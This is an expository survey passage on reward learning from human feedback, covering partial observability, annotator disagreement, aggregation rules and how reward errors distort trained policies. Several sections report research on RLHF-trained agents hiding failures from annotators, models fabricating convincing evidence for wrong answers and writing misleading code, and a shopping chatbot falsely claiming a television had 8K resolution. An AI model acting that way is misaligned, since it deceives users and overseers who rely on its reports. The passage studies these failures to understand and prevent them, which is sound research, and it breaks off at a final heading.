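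Lang and colleagues also consider an annotator who reasons perfectly and knows which policy produced each log, a case they call unrealistic. This annotator would value an error-free log at 0 if it came from the agent that hides everything and at 6 if it came from the honest agent, so both agents would get the right average.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each trajectory, the overestimation error is the amount by which Ĝ exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same in the other direction. (The free constant in Ĝ is set to zero.) Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors under each policy to define two ways in which a policy can be worse than another:

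- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy has a higher average overestimation error than the other policy, and it looks better to annotators.
- **Overjustification.** The policy has a lower average underestimation error than the other policy, and its true return is lower.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the meeting would have been more useful if it had left time to plan the next steps.

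Theorem 4.5 of "When Your AIs Deceive You" compares a policy π that looks best to annotators with a policy π* that is truly best, assuming neither is best in both senses. If observations are deterministic and RLHF has learned the return Ĝ from unlimited comparisons, π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*. The proof starts from an identity that holds for any policy: the average learned return minus the average true return equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. This difference is larger for π, which has a higher learned return and a lower true return than π*. So π must have more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification) or both.

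In the installation example, the average overestimation is 0 for the honest agent and 4.8 for the agent that hides failures. The average underestimation is 1.2 for both, because annotators always suspect that some successes are hidden failures. Switching from honesty to hiding therefore raises only the overestimation, which makes it a pure case of deceptive inflation.

An example from Lang and colleagues shows both problems. An agent has installed Python and can now stop, install the package NumPy with default settings, or install it with a detailed log. The default settings log only errors, so the log looks the same whether the agent installed NumPy successfully or never tried. Relative to stopping, a successful installation is worth 5 with default settings and 4 with a detailed log, because the user dislikes reading the log. A failed installation is worth −1. Half of all attempts succeed.

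| Action | True return | Learned return if annotators trust a quiet log 90% | Learned return if they trust it 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with default settings | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If annotators trust that a quiet log means the installation succeeded, the agent learns to do nothing and still gets credit for installing the software. Suspicious annotators lead it to write logs that nobody wants. The agent doesn't learn to choose the default installation at any level of trust, because stopping always produces the quiet log without the risk of a visible failure.

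Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because the reward implied by its policy also has to match the annotators' choices. Real people may do worse than these annotators, who calculate expected returns correctly from their beliefs.

### What a model of the annotator's beliefs can repair

Developers who knew the annotators' beliefs could build them into the training loss. The comparisons would then determine v(o) for every observation, up to a constant, and the question is whether this also determines G. According to Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2, another return function fits all the choices exactly when it has the form

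G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. Its average under the annotator's belief must be zero for every possible observation, and some reward function on states must be able to produce it as a return. If only G′ = 0 meets both conditions, the comparisons identify the return up to a constant. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, however many comparisons there are.

In the first installation example, let x be the return of a success and y the return of a hidden failure, and fix the return of a visible failure at −5. The comparisons then establish only that 0.8x + 0.2y = 3.6. The true values, x = 6 and y = −6, satisfy this equation, but so do x = 3 and y = 6, which would make hidden failures better than successes. An agent trained on those values would still hide its errors, even though the developers had modelled the annotators perfectly.

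In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears because the missing number can be calculated from other logs. Annotators can recognise three other trajectories: doing nothing, failing to install NumPy without Python, and failing to install it after Python. Because rewards add up over states, the return of stopping after Python equals the return of failing after Python, minus the return of failing without it, plus the return of doing nothing. If annotators trust a quiet log 90% of the time, the log's value is 4.5 above the return of stopping after Python, and dividing by 0.9 gives the correct value of 5 for a quiet success.

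Noisy information can be easier to correct for than missing information. Suppose success and failure are equally likely and worth 6 and −6, and a log records the outcome correctly 90% of the time. An annotator who knows this values the two possible logs at 4.8 and −4.8. Developers who also know it can divide the gap of 9.6 by 0.8 to recover the true gap of 12. They cannot recover it if the log is identical for both outcomes.

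Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that models the annotator's beliefs, using a simulated annotator whose beliefs were known. Standard RLHF led to a suboptimal policy in all four settings of their two examples, while the version that modelled beliefs found the best policy in three. They attribute one of these three successes to luck, because the data did not determine the return. In the fourth setting, the data also left the return ambiguous, and the agent kept hiding errors. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the annotator's choices lead to worse behaviour than ignoring beliefs.

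Developers would never know annotators' beliefs exactly. When there is no ambiguity, Theorem 5.4 bounds the effect of small errors in the belief model. If the model, written as a table of probabilities, is off by at most a sufficiently small amount δ, the error in the inferred return is at most δ times the size of the true return times a factor that depends on the beliefs. That factor can be large. In the NumPy example, if annotators trust a quiet log 90% of the time and developers assume 85%, developers infer a value of 5.3 for a quiet success instead of 5. If annotators trust it 10% of the time and developers assume 5%, developers infer 10 instead of 5.

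A practical version would also have to handle annotators whose beliefs differ, and environments too complex for anyone to hold beliefs about every detail. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features that affect the reward, such as whether the program works.

### A bound with inexact beliefs

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, consider a related problem with limited data. Here the learning algorithm has to reconstruct beliefs about the hidden state from recorded observations and actions, using an imperfect model of the environment. They assume a linear reward and n comparisons between trajectories of T steps. Leaving out logarithms and some constants, their bound on the error in the reward's weights is

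√d/(κ√n) + TLε/√ζ + B√ζ.

As in Zhu and colleagues' bound, d is the number of features, L limits the size of the features, and B limits the size of the weights. Error again counts most in directions that the compared pairs cover well. The new quantity ε is the average error in the reconstructed beliefs, and ζ is the strength of the regularisation that keeps the bound valid in poorly covered directions.

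Only the term with n, the estimation error, shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A small ζ magnifies the effect of wrong beliefs, but a large ζ adds error of its own. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ roughly in proportion to ε, which makes the last two terms of order √ε, so halving this part of the bound requires beliefs four times as accurate. Once n is well above the order of 1/ε, further comparisons hardly improve the bound. Because the bound is only an upper limit, the actual error may be smaller.

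The constants are too large for practical use. The formula for κ is the same as Zhu and colleagues' but with 2TLB in place of LB, so with LB = 1 and only ten steps, 1/κ is about 485 million. The bound also requires errors in the beliefs to fade over time. The condition for this is (1 − a)(4 − 3b) < 1, where a is the smallest overlap between the probabilities of the next state from any two current states, and b is the corresponding overlap for observations. The condition always fails when a = 0, as in many computer tasks, because a working system and a broken one usually stay different when they receive the same command.

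Zolnouri and Cayci also assume that annotators choose according to the correct beliefs and that only the algorithm's beliefs are wrong. If annotators underestimated how often an agent hides failures, this would cause an error that the bound does not include.

### Does RLHF raise approval without raising correctness?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks with known answers, so they could measure correctness and human approval separately. In one task, a model read a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark.

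For the questions, the researchers trained models against two reward models, one learned from human judgements on this task and the other from general votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. They then recruited 35 people to judge answers within three minutes, with the passage available, and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

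| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The judges were no lazier after RLHF, since they still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Some of their incorrect programs passed every test the judges wrote, and the code was harder to read. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

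Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the question task never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which the critics estimate was too little to answer 86% to 88% of the questions, so it could not learn to answer correctly. When the critics repeated the training, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

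Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed most of the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, but did not rerun the programming training.

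Wen's team told the critics that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators cannot check everything either. The original paper doesn't mention this and presents the training as standard. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when a reward model cannot check the facts than of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. Its human results still matter, because the trained models misled judges who had the passage.

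In later experiments, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025, *RLHS*) trained chatbots to advise customers in a simulated shop. Each customer needed a product with a particular feature, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. An AI model played the customer and supplied the preference labels. When this model judged the advice before learning how the purchase turned out, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's real benefit fell below zero. One trained chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer had asked for.

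*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements became more common.

### Letting annotators see more

The most direct remedy is to show annotators the consequences. Liang and colleagues trained a second chatbot on judgements that the simulated customer made after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. They tested both chatbots with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return what they had bought.

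| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

People who saw only the conversations could not tell the chatbots apart, but one chatbot served its customers much better. The utility score was −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price they paid.

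Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes used in training need not be perfect. An inaccurate simulation adds error to the labels, but the chatbot cannot influence it by exaggerating, as it can a customer's expectations. A shop is an easy case because one fact determines whether the purchase was a success. The researchers acknowledge that one simple simulation may not be enough when advice has complex, long-term effects.

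Occasional checks are less effective if developers mix them with the other labels. In the first installation example, suppose annotators learn the real outcome in a random 10% of comparisons between a hidden and a visible failure. They still choose the hidden failure 93% of the time overall, and the learned reward scores it 2.5 higher. More than 68% of these comparisons would need a check for the visible failure to score higher. If developers fit the checked comparisons separately, they would get the correct gap of −1 with any share of checks, as long as they had enough checked comparisons.

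The reward model also needs access to the information that annotators were missing. If it receives only the log, it must give hidden failures and successes the same score, even if every annotator knows the truth. When 20% of error-free logs conceal a failure, fully informed annotators still prefer an error-free log to a visible failure 85% of the time. The reward model would then score the error-free log 1.8 higher, so the agent would still learn to hide its errors. The reward models in Wen and colleagues' question task had the same limitation.

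It also matters who supplies the information. If annotators reward an agent for proving its success, it may learn to write long logs like those in the NumPy example. Developers can avoid this by recording the agent's actions themselves and testing the installed program. Lang and colleagues suggest that annotators could also question the agent about what happened, but training could distort its answers too. They describe getting a model to reliably report what it knows as an unsolved problem. Wen and colleagues add that most research on AI assistance for evaluators, such as AI-written critiques and debates between models, had not tested it on errors misleading enough to fool people.

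## What does a single reward represent when annotators disagree?

Annotators' choices can depend on information that the reward model never receives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call this hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning*. The term covers differences between annotators, mixtures of labelling instructions, facts that only the annotator knew, and momentary errors of judgement.

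They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and have no use for information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so they prefer answers that leave it out. Poorer students rely on that information to learn how they can afford college.

Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of utility from an answer that omits the grant, the other 20% gain 10 from an answer that includes it, and neither group gains anything from the other answer. The average utility is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for omitting the grant and 0.2 × 10 = 2 for including it. If all users choose the answer they prefer, the answer that omits the grant wins 80% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If R* means average utility, which is only one of its possible meanings, the learned reward ranks the two answers in the wrong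 order.

Noise in users' choices makes the fitted reward favour the option with the higher average utility only if the noise is large. If each user follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the well-off users choose omission 73% of the time and the others almost never do. Omission wins 58.5% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is higher by 0.34. At β = 0.1, omission wins only 47%, so the fitted reward favours inclusion. The utility differences, scaled by β, are now small enough that the logistic curve is nearly straight, so averaging the users' choice probabilities is almost the same as averaging their utilities.

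### Ranking by Borda count

When annotators compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, as in the example of the three mathematics solutions. Voting theory calls this average the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the result holds whatever the hidden context is.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. With q_ij again the probability that annotators choose response i over response j, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r_i to zero gives

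average over j of σ(r_i − r_j) = average over j of q_ij.

The right side is the Borda count of i, if we count a comparison of i with itself as a 50% win. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r_j) over j. By the equation, f(r_i) equals the Borda count of i. Since f is the same function for every response and increases with t, a response with a higher Borda count has a higher reward.

The Borda winner need not be the majority's favourite, even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose five annotators always choose the response they like better. Three of them rank the responses A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average win rate of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The fitted rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B gets the highest reward although most annotators prefer A to either alternative.

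A may also have the highest average utility. If the first three annotators value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the other two value them at 0, 2 and 1, the averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. Every majority vote agrees with average utility, but the fitted reward still ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If A's three supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, which would put A first.

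Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower group. Critics object that this rewards bland answers. Many developers take the majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward. This amounts to using the Copeland rule instead of Borda count. The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, and it would put A first.

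Borda count scores a response by where each annotator ranks it, not by how much it matters to them. Poorer students who gain 10 from information about the grant therefore have no more influence than if they gained 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### When the fit matches average utility

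The fitted reward ranks responses by average utility if hidden context acts like noise with the same distribution for every response. An annotator's utility for response a is ū(a) + ε(a), where ū(a) is the average over all annotators and the noise ε(a) is this annotator's deviation from it. Theorem 3.2 of *Distributional Preference Learning* also assumes that the deviations are independent across responses and that two deviations can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. The probability that a beats b is then the same increasing function of ū(a) − ū(b) for every pair, so Borda count and average utility give the same order.

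The Pell Grant example violates these conditions because the deviations are −2 or 8 for inclusion but 0.2 or −0.8 for omission, and a single fact about the user determines both.

Processing the comparisons differently would not solve the problem in general. By Theorem 3.4, every deterministic method that uses only such comparisons ranks average utilities wrongly for some population, even with unlimited data. For example, if the poorer students gained 2 from inclusion instead of 10, the average value of inclusion would be 0.4 and omission would be better. But users who always choose what they prefer would make the same choices in either case.

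Halpern and colleagues note that the problem remains when annotators choose noisily, unless their choice probabilities are linear in the difference in utility. With β = 1, a population in which everyone gains 0.34 from omission also chooses omission 58.5% of the time. No number of comparisons of these two answers could distinguish that population from the one in which a fifth of users badly need the information.

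### Learning a distribution of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In one version, response a has a normal distribution with mean μ_a and standard deviation s_a, and

P(annotator prefers a to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b)/√(s_a² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version spreads probability over a fixed list of reward values. The spread represents hidden context, so it does not vanish as data accumulate.

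To summarise the effect of hidden context on a whole dataset, they use the explained variance,

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

They tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. A reward model trained on both halves is not given the instruction each annotator followed. They also checked how often standard reward models scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers.

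| Training labels | r², normal version | r², categorical version | Standard model prefers harmful answer | Standard model's accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the mixed data, so the method detected the conflict without any information about the two instructions. The absolute r² values are less informative because they depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. The method also cannot identify the kind of hidden context, since ordinary noise widens the distributions too.

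The researchers then scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises answers that some annotators would strongly reject. The categorical model preferred the harmful answer on 13.4% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 20.3% for the model using a normal distribution and 25.1% for the standard model. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. The researchers tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained on them. This scoring method makes sense when some annotators object to an answer because it is dangerous. It would be less suitable for the Pell Grant example, where an answer can divide users because a minority needs it.

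### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

It would help to know whether annotators disagree because they belong to groups with different preferences. But if each comparison comes from a new, anonymous annotator, the data contain only the overall share of votes for each response. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three situations that all produce an even split.

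| What lies behind the split | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, disagrees | Annotators who would call it a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone finds A and B equally good but has to choose | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Developers would want to average out the noise in the first case, serve the two groups differently in the second, and perhaps ask a better question in the third. They cannot tell which case they face from anonymous forced choices, but they can identify the second by asking the same annotators twice and the third by allowing ties.

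Repeated labels also measure how much lasting disagreement there is. Let m be an annotator's probability of choosing A minus their probability of choosing B. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

(disagreement between annotators) − (disagreement of annotators with themselves) = half the variance of m across annotators.

The InstructGPT contractors disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. If they had also reversed their own choices 27% of the time when asked again, none of that disagreement would have been lasting. The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent apart from the annotator's fixed leaning, so annotators who remember their first answer would make disagreement look more lasting than it is.

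The researchers tested these results only on synthetic data. Their guarantee also requires many labels for a single pair. If the variance of m and the share of ties are each at least 0.1 from the thresholds that determine what developers should do, about 15,000 repeated pairs of labels, 61,000 single labels and 960 labels with a tie option are enough to choose correctly with 95% confidence. Far fewer labels worked in simulations, but typical preference datasets have one label per pair.

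Two choices by the same annotator can also reveal groups, even if the annotator never sees the same pair twice. Suppose half of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Annotators then split evenly on every pair, just as they would if all six rankings were equally common. But in the first population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the second, only a third of those who prefer A to B do. Asking annotators to pick the best of the three also distinguishes the populations, since nobody in the first would pick B, but a third of the second would.

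*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that identifying annotator types requires rankings of at least three responses. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild conditions if rewards are linear in known features. The InstructGPT contractors ranked four to nine responses at a time, so their data contained some information about annotator types, but a loss that treats each pair separately does not use it. With annotator identities, developers could also link a person's choices across prompts.

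A model can predict overall vote shares well but predict each group's choices poorly. *Position*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, simulates two groups with opposite preferences over five attributes. The fitted weights were close to zero because the groups' preferences cancelled out. The model's mean squared error was 0.008 for the overall choice probabilities but 0.06 to 0.07 within the groups, where its predictions were typically off by about 25 percentage points. As the groups grew further apart, the ratio of within-group error to overall error rose from 1.08 to 4.32.

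The simulation cannot show how common such groups are, because its designers built in the conflict. According to the paper, researchers who claim to represent diverse preferences should disclose the make-up of the groups, the results within each group, how much the data leave unidentified, and how far the conclusions depend on the assumed mixture of groups.

### How near-duplicate answers distort the reward

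Asking annotators to choose among three or more responses creates a problem of its own if developers fit the usual formula, in which the probability of choosing response i is

exp(r_i) / (sum of exp(r_j) over the responses on offer).

This formula builds in Luce's assumption that adding a third option never changes the odds between the other two, which economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of people choose "dog" and half choose "cat", the formula predicts that adding "feline" will reduce the share for "dog" to a third. But dog lovers would still choose "dog", and cat lovers would split between "cat" and "feline".

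Suppose 60% of annotators prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer short ones. They choose from two nearly identical detailed answers and one short answer. Each detailed answer gets 30% of the votes and the short one gets 40%, so the fitted reward puts the short answer ahead by log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. If annotators had compared only one detailed answer with the short one, the fitted reward would have put the detailed answer ahead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

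Xu and colleagues found the same reversal with real text, using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 responses to a question about whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, in a setting where a large majority of annotators preferred GPT-4's more informative style. A reward model trained on choices between pairs of responses correctly scored new GPT-4 responses higher. When annotators instead chose among three GPT-4 responses and one GPT-3.5 response, the reward model scored GPT-3.5 responses higher. If annotators who prefer GPT-4 split their votes evenly among its three responses, the reversal occurs whenever they make up less than 75% of annotators.

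A base model that already writes mostly popular answers makes the problem worse, because annotators then split their votes among more answers of the popular kind. Xu and colleagues derive a formula for the case of two kinds of answer. If 80% of the base model's answers are of the more popular kind and annotators pick the best of four, the formula implies that the fitted reward favours the less popular kind unless at least 66% of annotators prefer the popular kind.

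Standard RLHF largely avoids this error by using pairs, but near-duplicates can still change a Borda ranking. In the earlier example with five annotators, B ranked first with an average win rate of 70%, compared with 60% for A. Adding three paraphrases of A, each tied with A, would reverse the ranking even if every annotator's preferences stayed the same, because A would then win 54% of its comparisons and B would win 52%.

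Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Paraphrases then share roughly the weight of one answer. The correction depends on a measure of similarity, so developers have to decide which differences between answers matter.

### Richer representations expose more disagreement

Annotators who are each consistent can produce a cycle when their preferences are combined. If a third of annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. These choices fail the cycle test, so no reward fits them exactly. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, and its cross-entropy is 0.057 above the minimum.

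Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such conflicts depend on the reward model's representation, meaning the features from which it calculates the score. They prove that the excess cross-entropy is exactly the sum of two parts:

- **Embedding loss** comes from giving the same features to responses that annotators distinguish.
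- **Agreement cost** comes from forcing the remaining choice probabilities onto a single scale.

If the features cannot distinguish A from C in the example, the two are treated as one response, which is chosen over B 50% of the time on average. A single reward fits this average perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and the embedding loss is 0.057. If the features distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but no single reward can fit the cycle in the preferences, so the full 0.057 becomes agreement cost.

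Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the excess loss for rewards of moderate size,

2e + (ℓ²/2)P, with ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

Here e is the average squared error that merging responses causes in the choice probabilities, and P is a weighted share of triples that form a cycle in which every majority exceeds 50% by at least δ. As the representation gets finer, e falls, but the guaranteed lower bound on P rises.

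In experiments with synthetic data, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. Their total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. A representation that preserves all the old distinctions and adds new ones can still express every old reward, so adding features this way cannot raise the lowest achievable total. The higher totals must come from something else, such as how the researchers fitted or restricted the rewards. The decomposition does show that a larger network cannot remove the part of the loss that comes from disagreement.

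Halpern and colleagues report that a reward that is linear in a limited set of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. The reward uses the same weights for every comparison, so a better fit on the other comparisons can outweigh the error on that pair.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the cost of relying on comparisons by distortion. This is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the learned policy, for the worst possible population. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

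(β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited users. Without a KL penalty, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number.

| β | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

To see where the limit comes from, suppose β = 5 and 2.5% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority nearly always chooses the special response, while the majority chooses the alternative only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so choices split evenly on every pair. The special response has 2.5 times the average utility of the others, but it can't be identified from the comparisons.

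Losses in average utility can be greater when β is larger, because more reliable choices reveal less about how much each user cares. At β = 1, even RLHF keeps at least 85% of the best average utility.

Once a KL limit keeps the policy close to the reference policy, the worst case for RLHF grows exponentially with β. Consider three responses and β = 10:

| Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
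|---|---|---|---|
| 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C beats both A and B almost every time, but because a few users love B, it beats C slightly more often than A does, 0.025% of the time compared with 0.022%. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the fitted reward therefore ranks B above A. If the reference policy almost never writes C, the trained policy effectively chooses between A and B, and it chooses B even though A's average utility is 500 times as high.

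The example depends on annotators mostly comparing responses with one that the reference policy rarely generates. Developers usually collect comparisons of text generated by the reference policy, so a mismatch this extreme should be uncommon. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses are sampled from the reference policy.

### Separate rewards and policies for groups

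If a chatbot can identify which users need information about the grant, it can include that information only for them. Average utility in the Pell Grant example is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, compared with 2 from always including it.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that takes a user's known groups into account. The groups can overlap, and each training user supplies one comparison. With enough data, the policy matches the best possible distortion bound in every group at once. If almost all members of a group share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users.

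The researchers tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They trained it on one simulated comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. But developers have to name the groups in advance, and the guarantee does not protect a minority within a group they did not divide.

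Other methods try to find the groups from the data. Halpern and colleagues describe a small collection of reward models whose combined choices match the observed vote shares. Different populations can produce the same shares, so these models need not correspond to real groups. Personalised rewards avoid this problem by using several choices from each user, but they may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views.

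Personalisation is also impossible when one decision affects many people, as in the allocation of donated kidneys. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) stress that even perfect knowledge of everyone's preferences does not settle how to combine them. Assuming that utilities are linear in known features, they show how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. They also study random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. If all students had to receive the same answer, random dictatorship would include information about the grant 20% of the time, for an average utility of 1.04, compared with 0.8 if the information were always omitted.

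### Nash learning from human feedback

Some methods drop the scalar reward altogether. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model of which response people would prefer in each pair, and then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Formally, it chooses

the π that maximises, over all policies, the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where each policy supplies a response and P is the chance that people prefer the one from π. In practice, developers approach this solution by training a policy against versions of itself.

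Without a KL penalty, the solution for a single prompt is a maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory. If one response wins a majority against every other, the policy always gives that response, so the five annotators from earlier would get A instead of B. In the cycle where each majority is two-thirds, the policy gives each response a third of the time. Exact copies of a response do not affect the outcome, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can.

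Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. This holds for any reference policy, any KL limit and any way of choosing the compared pairs that gives every pair some chance of appearing. Nash learning therefore avoids the exponential losses possible with RLHF.

Nash learning still cannot capture how strongly people feel. In the Pell Grant example, a majority prefers omitting the information, so Nash learning without a penalty would always omit it, just as RLHF would. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical utilities by least squares would recover the correct averages of 2 and 0.8. This would require ratings that mean the same thing across users, but Ziegler and colleagues found it hard to get even consistent ratings.

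## How do errors in the learned reward change the trained model?

The last step of RLHF turns errors in the learned reward into changes in behaviour, and some errors have far larger effects than others. Let e(x, y) = r̂(x, y) − R*(x, y) be the error on a response. With the KL penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/λ). Replacing r̂ with R* + e gives

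π̂(y|x) = π*(y|x) exp(e(x, y)/λ) / N(x),

where π* is the ideal policy, which the same penalty would produce from the true reward, and N(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. So training on r̂ multiplies the ideal probability of each response by exp(error/λ). An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels. A large overestimate of a single response does not, however rare the response is.

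Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 99.9% of the time and a bad answer 0.1% of the time. The ordinary answer has a true and learned reward of 1. The bad answer has a true reward of 0 but a learned reward of 11. The average error is only 0.011. The mistake would also barely affect accuracy on held-out comparisons, because only about 0.2% of random pairs of answers from the reference policy include exactly one bad answer.

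| Penalty weight λ | Share of bad answers | Average learned reward | Average true reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 13% | 2.29 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 96% | 10.57 | 0.04 | 6.43 |

At λ = 1, the ideal policy would give the bad answer 0.04% of the time. The trained policy gives it 96% of the time, because overestimating its reward by 11 multiplies its odds by exp(11), or about 60,000. An equally large underestimate would only make an answer rarer, which matters mainly if the answer was excellent.

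Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats RLHF as an exponential reweighting that can amplify errors in the reward. Gans adds that even without such errors, concentrating a model on one fixed objective has a downside if users' objectives differ or later change.

### When does the KL penalty protect the policy?

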